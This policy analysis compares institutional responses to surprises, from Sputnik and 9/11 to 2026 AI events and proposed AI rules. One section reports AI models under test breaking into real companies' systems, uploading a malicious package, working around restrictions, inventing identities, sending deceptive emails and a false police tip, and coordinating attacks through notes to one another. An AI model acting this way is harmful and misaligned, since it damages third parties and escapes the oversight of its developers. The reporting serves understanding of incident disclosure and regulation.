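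On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Acts of Congress keep their wording, since a president cannot amend them by order.

Renaming AI "superintelligence" gives developers no new duties, but it may make official warnings harder to interpret. Researchers have long used the word to mean a system far better than people at almost everything, which does not yet exist. An official who wants to warn about such a system now has to use a term that also covers spam filters and airport cameras. Intelligence agencies spent years trying to get analysts to use words such as "likely" in one fixed sense so that readers could understand warnings and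 act on them.

On the same day Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks in it:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into systems in unintended ways.
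2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. The clause on unintended break-ins was clearly a response to that summer's incidents. An outside audit could find things that a company's own staff overlook, but the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

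A company that breaks a public promise might face a claim for deceiving its customers or investors. A court would probably have to decide what a phrase such as "independent external auditor" had promised, and the claim would come after the damage. So the accord commits the companies to more than the August framework does, but it is harder to enforce, because the administration behind the framework has shown it will use export controls.

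### Models that acted on real systems

OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. At a security conference in August, two of its researchers traced the episode to early May. According to Nolan's summary, AI agents testing an unreleased model were struggling with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal code store. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents divided up work and shared partly finished attacks. About two months passed between the first odd behaviour and the company's public statement.

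Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide anything. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

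In a similar case, a contractor called Irregular set up a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly, and the model reached the internet, broke into another company's service and made changes there. In September The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed break-ins too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Government testers were surprised too. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6. It stressed that these were not 19 separate incidents but came from a few connected behaviours, such as inventing identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It published its account within weeks and began building monitoring to catch such behaviour as it happened.

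In October Anthropic reported a wider group of cases, from its tests and everyday internal use, in which models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models had usually worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July its small model Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and a Business Times report, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

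Delays like this matter because a mistake can recur until someone notices it. If a faulty test setup causes one break-in every two weeks, a company that takes two months to notice will have about four break-ins before it can repair the setup, while a company that notices within two days will usually have one.

The new American rules seem to have played little part in any of this. In September Axios reported that the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents involving unreleased models. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. European law does require reports of serious incidents, but its exemption for testing may apply to most of these incidents. So the victims, the public and foreign regulators mostly learned what the companies chose to tell them.

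Section 4 of the June order concerns AI break-ins, but Trump aimed it at criminals. The main American law against hacking generally requires intent, so a company whose badly configured test attacks a third party would be hard to prosecute.

The framework's classified test measures how well a model can attack a computer, but these incidents depended on whether the model was connected to the internet and whether it stopped when the evidence suggested that its targets were real. A highly capable model would have harmed nobody in a properly isolated network, and Haiku 4.5 misled a police department even though it would fall below any sensible threshold for frontier models. Because companies submit a model only when it is nearly ready for release, a review would often begin after the riskiest internal testing was over.

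After OpenAI's announcement, other companies had a strong reason to search their records, and people who look harder find more, so the run of disclosures does not show that models became more reckless that summer. The companies' and AISI's own changes are the most useful result so far. They would have done more good in the spring, since ordinary isolation would almost certainly have prevented the break-ins, according to the British minister for AI.

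### A refuted assumption in October

On 26 October OpenAI released a proof by its AI that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science, is that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. The new method takes 2^o(n) time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n.

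Computer security depends on some problems being hard to solve, so this was an obvious time for governments to check their guidance. It is unclear whether any government body has since revised it. They had less need to do so than the headlines might suggest, because standards agencies such as NIST choose key lengths by estimating the computing needed for the best known attack, and do not rely on this hypothesis.

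Suppose an attacker turns the search for a 128-bit encryption key into a 3-SAT problem with 10,000 variables. Trying every key takes at most 2¹²⁸ attempts, so the new method would help only if it took fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps, which means an exponent below 0.0128 per variable. The theorem guarantees that the exponent per variable eventually falls below any positive number as problems grow, but the problem might have to be astronomically large first. A sensible review would examine how the method performs at the sizes used in real encryption.

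The timing is more troubling for early warning. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's refutation on 16 October, with no human input. At least one company therefore had the key idea ten days before the public heard of any refutation. The June order covers access to models, not discoveries, so it would not require a developer whose model found a practical attack on common encryption to tell anyone. A short rule requiring developers to report such results privately would add almost no burden.

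### Who has to prove what

By the end of November two groups of AI executives had proposed firmer rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic called a clause overriding some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

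On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

| Rule or proposal | What sets it off | Fable 5's suspension in June | Break-ins during tests |
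|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | A developer offers a closed, highly capable model | No protection, since the suspension relied on export law | Review would usually begin too late |
| September accord | Nothing; the checks run all the time | No effect on the government | Would cover them, but reports go to the company's own board |
| Anthropic's bill | The government persuades a court | Commerce would have needed a judge's agreement | Too small to meet the court test |
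| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model reaches an agreed limit | Depends on where the limit was | Could cover the strongest models, but not Haiku 4.5 |

Anthropic's court test would probably have prevented the June suspension. The Commerce Department would have had to present its evidence, and Anthropic could have answered that several weaker models found the same flaws. Officials would have had good reason to consult the government's own testers first. The bill would therefore help officials tell which cases warrant action, as well as raise the threshold for acting.

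The threshold looks much too high for a short suspension. In the earlier example, where the harm was 100, suspending a model cost 2 and fixing a real danger cost 10, suspension was worthwhile if the chance of a real danger striking during the investigation was above about 2.2% (2 divided by 90). A judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would demand a chance above 50%, more than twenty times as high. The word "imminent" also raises the same difficulty as in 2002, since a model, like a hidden weapon, may give no visible sign before it does harm.

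American judges handle a similar problem with temporary restraining orders. They can grant these quickly on limited evidence, and the orders normally expire within two weeks unless someone proves a stronger case. A similar rule would allow a brief suspension and then require proof, which is close to what Conner wants from Congress. Commerce's suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

Altman and Brockman put the burden on developers. A limit on what companies may build could also cover internal testing, when the break-ins happened, whereas the August framework applies only just before release. But someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and developers outside the agreement, including the Chinese ones, could exceed the limit.

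The agreement would also need a metric. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and companies can compare results on the same text.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, or training by reward. DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the last two objections. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but did not teach it to predict text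 any better, so a limit on perplexity could have missed almost the whole gain. A developer could also easily game the limit by making its model predict ordinary text a little worse.

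## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. Deciding which event counts as the next surprise takes some judgment. Israel, for example, had smaller surprises in 2006 and 2011 before the Hamas attack.

| Case | Warning beforehand | What the new text said about uncertainty | What it bound anyone to do | Threshold or discrimination | Next surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
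| Sputnik, 1957 | Officials expected a Soviet satellite by the end of the year | The Gaither panel had "too few solid facts" but wanted action at once | Defense Department: twelve reports to the Council | Lower threshold for Soviet missiles; better discrimination once Corona worked | Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
| US strategy after 11 September 2001 | General warnings of deaths on American soil | Act "even if uncertainty remains" about time and place | Almost nothing | Lower threshold | No banned weapons in Iraq, 2003 |
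| US intelligence reform, 2004 | 340 reform proposals in ten years; doubts about Curveball | Analysts must express and explain it | Analysts: nine standards, though graders skip accuracy | Unknown, because the agencies publish no scores | Airliner bomb over Detroit, 2009 |
| Israel after 1973 | King Hussein, secret agents and a junior officer | Nobody can promise certain warning | Government: several assessing staffs and a permanent office of dissent | Unclear | Hamas attack, 2023 |
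| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 | GPT-3 on sale since 2020 | EU and US: thresholds may need changing. Britain: wait until understanding has "matured" | EU: duties on developers. US: reporting, until January 2025. Britain: nothing | EU and US: a new threshold. Britain: better discrimination through testing | DeepSeek R1, below both thresholds |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Published papers and a preview | Very little | Nvidia: licences for one chip, for three months | Better discrimination through CAISI's tests | Claude Mythos, April 2026 |
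| Claude Mythos, April to June 2026 | AISI's published trend and Anthropic's own briefing | Very little | Agencies: deadlines. Developers: nothing | Possibly better discrimination through a secret test; lower threshold in the June suspension | Break-ins by models under test |
| After the Mythos order, from July 2026 | Odd behaviour at OpenAI in May | Unknown, because the framework is secret | Developers: voluntary reviews and a "morally binding" accord | Unknown | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October |

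### Warnings usually existed, but few were precise

Someone had given a warning in every case, but the warnings varied greatly in quality. American officials predicted the date of the first satellite to within a few months, while the commission that in 1999 foresaw deaths on American soil gave no date or target. *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief by Erik Dahl, quotes the scholar James Wirtz's "first law of intelligence failure", which holds that after a surprise attack investigators always find that the information was already in the intelligence system.

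The law holds partly because investigators look so hard. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, makes a similar point about predictions. People remember that Winston Churchill foresaw the danger of German militarism but forget that he expected the Gallipoli landings to succeed and underestimated Gandhi. Anyone who counts only the warnings that came true will overrate the people who gave them.

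Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thinks general warnings are of little use. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he argues that a government prevents an attack when it has precise intelligence and leaders who are willing to listen. Burkett (2017), a CIA historian who reviewed the book, reports that Dahl rejects Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, in which the Americans had the signals but lost them in the noise. Dahl thinks they had never collected anything specific enough to act on.

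This fits the American cases better than the Israeli ones. By 2023 Israel had Hamas's plan and a sergeant's report that Hamas had rehearsed it, so it did not lack precise warnings. Dahl's second condition covers that failure, but Burkett objects that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl still blames the intelligence agency, assuming the warning was unclear. Claude Mythos is a better example of both conditions being met, since Anthropic's warning was specific and officials acted on it at once.

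### The same uncertainty supported action and delay

In national security, institutions mostly treated uncertainty as a reason to act. The Gaither panel and the 2002 strategy both did so, and the Agranat Commission criticised Israel's chief of staff for waiting until the enemy's intentions were clear. In AI, most American texts hardly mentioned uncertainty, and Britain made the one careful argument for waiting. Both fields had exceptions. Eisenhower's Council put off the national shelter programme, and by November 2026 Britain's prime minister was treating uncertainty about AI as a reason to hurry.

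Hardly any of these documents gave a probability or named the evidence that would change the conclusion, and without those, uncertainty is compatible with nearly any policy. The direction in which institutions changed their stance probably depended less on uncertainty than on which kind of error people had just seen. After an attack, the deaths are evidence that a threat was missed. Nobody had died because ChatGPT was released, and the companies that a rule would burden were there to object.

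Research on disasters supports the idea that visible harm matters. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as *focusing events*, sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay attention to a problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did damage that everyone could see, and Birkland credits public anger with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to less policy change. Its effects were much harder to see, and the field was already polarised. By that standard, it is slightly surprising that the European Union regulated general-purpose models. It probably did so because it already had a half-finished bill.

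### New instruments did more than new wording

The clearest gains in discrimination came from new ways of observing. Corona's photographs reduced both misses and false alarms, and CAISI's unpublished test questions showed that DeepSeek was further behind than it said. Nobody has shown a comparable gain from Directive 203, which changed how American analysts write.

Instruments can also fail, as Israel's border fence did in 2023. Wording matters when it allows forecasts to be scored. Mandel and Barnes could measure the Canadian analysts' accuracy only because the analysts had written numerical probabilities in their drafts.

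Useful information often comes from people. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010 that were never carried out or did no serious harm. He found 89 plots inside the United States that somebody other than the plotters had stopped. The authorities relied on informants, undercover agents or tips from the public in 66 of them, while intercepted communications played a part in 11 and the interrogation of detainees in 7. In one case, a shop assistant copying a customer's videotape saw men firing rifles and chanting, and told the police. The FBI put two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before arresting the men for planning to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey.

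Dahl concludes that agencies foil most plots by collecting precise information and seldom by "connecting the dots", the aim of much of the 2004 reform. He admits that studying only failed plots leaves a serious gap in his evidence. Without the plots that succeeded, his list can't be used to tell whether tips made a difference. Suppose that another 30 plots had succeeded. If the authorities had also had tips or informants in 22 of them, plots with tips would have failed 75% of the time and the others 74%, so the tips would have made almost no difference. If they had had them in only 6, plots with tips would have failed 92% of the time and the others 49%.

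Some of the successes may also have been false alarms. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, but were not plotting anything when the FBI arrested them in 2002. Researchers at Syracuse University found that, in the five years after September 2001, only about one in five cases against people the government classed as international terrorists ended in a conviction.

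Still, Dahl's comparison of two 1993 plots in New York is hard to dismiss. In February Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later the agencies that had failed to prevent the bombing, with their structure unchanged, stopped a second group that was planning to blow up the United Nations headquarters and two tunnels into Manhattan. Dahl thinks the first attack made investigators look harder and senior officials readier to listen. That could be a threshold shift, but the FBI also had an informant in the second group, and an informant provides much better evidence than most warnings do.

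### Most of the ideas were already on the shelf

In *The World Changed Today*, Birkland (2004) found that the attacks of September 2001 opened the way for policies based largely on existing ideas, with some real innovation in cockpit security. The other cases are similar. Officials had commissioned the Gaither study before Sputnik, Yadin had proposed new research staffs for Israel ten years before the 1973 war, and Slovenia had added general-purpose systems to the European draft a year before ChatGPT.

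A response is better judged by whether it addresses the weakness the surprise exposed than by whether the idea is old. Plans for reconnaissance satellites already existed in 1957, and they became the best response to any of the eight surprises because satellites addressed American ignorance about Soviet missiles. Removing Saddam Hussein was also an existing idea in 2001, and it led to the worst response. Invading Iraq did nothing about al-Qaeda's ability to get hijackers into the country.

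Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses into five patterns:

1. Officials change policy quickly and hardly investigate.
2. They publish an investigation that is plainly incomplete.
3. They investigate and change policy, but the changes have little to do with the findings.
4. They investigate carefully and then change nothing.
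5. They investigate carefully and change policy as a result.

Birkland thinks only the last is real learning and calls the reports from the first three "fantasy learning documents", written mostly for show. His example of the third is the Department of Homeland Security, which the government launched two days before it set up the 9/11 Commission. His example of the fifth is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, which led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and protect the wings from falling foam.

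Few of the eight cases fit a single pattern. The 2002 strategy is closest to the first. Britain's testing institute looked like the fourth for most of its existence, because no law followed it. Israel's response to 1973 is nearest to the fifth, but it still ended in a second disaster, so careful learning does not guarantee success. NASA had an easier problem because its engineers could fire foam at a wing panel and see whether it broke, while the Agranat Commission could not test whether different analysts would have read Sadat correctly.

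A rewrite also tends to suit the surprise that prompted it. The European compute threshold missed the next model to cause a shock, and the hacking clause in Trump's June 2026 order was written with criminals in mind and did not fit models that broke out during tests. Israel is the exception, because its second surprise was so much like its first. Focusing on one surprise can also weaken preparation for other events. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a summary of his publications, he and a co-author found that the national focus on homeland security after 2001 eroded the government's ability to manage disasters more than the division of powers between Washington and the states did, and that this became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

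### Does a threat make institutions rigid?

In management research, the best-known theory of behaviour after a shock comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They proposed that when something threatens an organisation's vital interests, its members take in less information, decisions move up the hierarchy, and everyone relies on what they know best. They based the argument on earlier studies, including experiments on people under stress, and collected no new data.

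Staw and colleagues' theory and Birkland's both predict that institutions will turn to old ideas after a shock, but they differ on whose. In Birkland's account, outsiders and reformers get something they have wanted for years. In Staw and colleagues' account, the organisation does more of what it was already doing, as when Rumsfeld decided that the September 11 attacks had confirmed his plan.

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 fits the theory well. A few senior officials acted on one report, used a familiar legal tool, and apparently did not ask the government's own testers first. Other cases show the opposite pattern. The Agranat Commission deliberately broke up a monopoly on assessment, and the European code of practice drew on about a thousand participants. The quick decisions look much more rigid than the ones that took months, which would be a reason to make emergency measures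 expire unless renewed.

That pattern is a guess based on a handful of cases. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat-rigidity theory and found that scholars often strayed from its assumptions and still need to clarify which threats produce rigidity. Until they do, the theory can explain a rigid response after the event but is little help in predicting the next one.

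### Where AI differs from national security

Egypt and Hamas worked to reassure the people they meant to attack, whereas DeepSeek published its methods and Anthropic briefed officials before its announcement. Officials who missed the AI warnings had mostly not read them, which is an easier problem to fix than deception. Warnings about AI are also easier to check afterward, because an enemy can call off an attack, but a model that can write exploits keeps that ability.

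This difference may be shrinking, because companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves and sometimes take months to report what a model has done. They also have reasons to exaggerate what a model can do.

**The cases differ in who controls the evidence.** The American government owned the Corona satellites and their photographs, but Britain's AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. Outsiders have trouble examining the evidence in both fields. In national security the government can at least check its own record, while in AI it may be one of the outsiders.

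**The intervals between events were much shorter in 2026.** The Cuban missile crisis came five years after Sputnik, and the Hamas attack came fifty years after the 1973 war. In 2026 the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed his order. If models keep improving at the rate AISI has measured for cyber tasks, a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models that can complete tasks about 28 times as long as models could when drafting began.

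Short intervals do help an institution find out sooner whether it is improving. Israeli analysts could serve a whole career without seeing whether the reforms of 1974 worked against a major attack. An AI institute that records its forecasts of model capabilities can check them several times a year.

### Two remedies: prepare for failure, and keep score

Danzig argues in *Driving in the Dark* that governments should plan on the assumption that their long-term predictions will be wrong. He cites Tetlock's fifteen-year study, in which 284 experts answered more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics and did little better than simple rules for extrapolating trends. He also notes that well-paid stock market investors with excellent data and a single clear goal rarely beat the average for long. Forecasters of war have worse data and face opponents who try to mislead them.

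He recommends that the Pentagon change how it buys equipment in five ways: it should decide faster but leave some choices until late in a project, use factories that can switch products quickly, buy equipment that adapts to many uses, build more equipment for the short term, and have different designs compete, even if that means some duplication. Faster decisions help because they shorten the period that anyone has to predict. In Iraq, roadside bombs caused between half and four-fifths of American deaths from mid-2005 to early 2008. The main types of bomb were apparent by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on requests for better-protected vehicles until late 2007.

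Danzig's approach puts off a choice, as the British argument for waiting does, but he wants the project to continue in the meantime so that designers can settle the details when they know more. The European AI Act works a little like this, since the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. RAND's review of its work on planning adds the condition that planners should fix their triggers in advance.

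Danzig shows convincingly that long-range forecasts fail, but his evidence for the remedies is weaker. He relies mainly on examples and does not compare programmes that followed his advice with others that did not. Preparing for everything is also expensive, as Israel found when it tried to maintain a very large army. His advice works best where the precaution is cheap and useful against many dangers, such as repairing software flaws quickly or isolating computers used to test AI.

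In a later study at Danzig's own institute, the Center for a New American Security, Kathryn McNabb Cochran and Gregory Tozzi rejected the choice between agility and prediction as a "false dichotomy", according to Nextgov's *The future of prediction in an unpredictable world* (2017). Danzig would partly agree, since he also favours better foresight. His examples mostly concern decades, while forecasts over a few months can be quite good.

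There is direct evidence on how to improve those shorter forecasts. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies' research arm paid for. Between August 2014 and June 2015 the volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All of them took a 90-minute course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

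- *Outcome accountability*: only the accuracy of the forecasts counted.
- *Process accountability*: the quality of the work counted. Half the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons.
- *Hybrid accountability*: both counted equally.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score for the result. Scores here run from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, a person would score 0.28 by always giving the right answer a 63% chance, and 0.33 by giving it 59%. The difference was modest, but it grew over the ten months.

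In a separate comparison, forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.41, equivalent to about 55%. They also had no training or feedback and were recruited differently, so accountability may not explain the whole gap. Training probably explains little of it, because untrained forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy did as well as trained ones.

Process accountability helped people learn from one another. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. An agency whose analysts share their work would therefore probably do best with the hybrid, which loses little accuracy.

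American intelligence agencies use something close to the process version, since ODNI's graders score reports on other qualities but not on accuracy. The experiment suggests that they should add accuracy, as Tetlock and Mellers, who were among the researchers, had long argued. Dismissing a general after one disaster is also a form of outcome accountability, but the experiment does not support it. The volunteers in the outcome group received a new score about three times a month, whereas one result is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

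The volunteers also had no careers at stake, and their questions had clear answers within months. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. Institutions have few such chances with surprise attacks and more with AI.

### What eight cases cannot settle

All eight cases were included because a surprise occurred. Dahl's list of foiled plots has the opposite selection problem, which limits its conclusions in the same way. Warnings preceded all eight surprises, but nobody has counted how many equally good warnings were not followed by a surprise. The table would also leave out a government that rewrote its strategy and then avoided a surprise, so the cases probably make rewrites look worse than they are.

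Successes missing from the public record are hard to recover. The National Counterterrorism Center's public database left out foiled attacks. In 2005 the White House listed ten plots that it said the United States and its allies had disrupted, but years later Dahl could find out little about several of them. He could not establish why 24 of the 176 plots he studied had failed. Agencies have good reasons to keep their methods secret, but they also like to claim credit, so the successes they announce are not a fair sample either.

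Eight cases is also a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Six are mainly American, two of them respond to the same attacks, and the last grew directly out of the one before it. Even if the cases were a random sample and only 70% of all surprises came after a warning, there would be about a 6% chance that all eight did. The records are uneven too. Historians have had decades to read the files on Sputnik, while much of what the public knows about the summer of 2026 comes from company statements and unnamed officials.

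Comparisons that hold more things constant would be stronger evidence. In 2022 the American, French and German governments received much the same warning about Ukraine, and only the American government believed it. The World Trade Center bombing and the plot that followed it allow a similar comparison, because the same agencies were involved and only the shock of the bombing came in between. The AI institutes could supply many more comparisons if they recorded what they expected from each new model before testing it.
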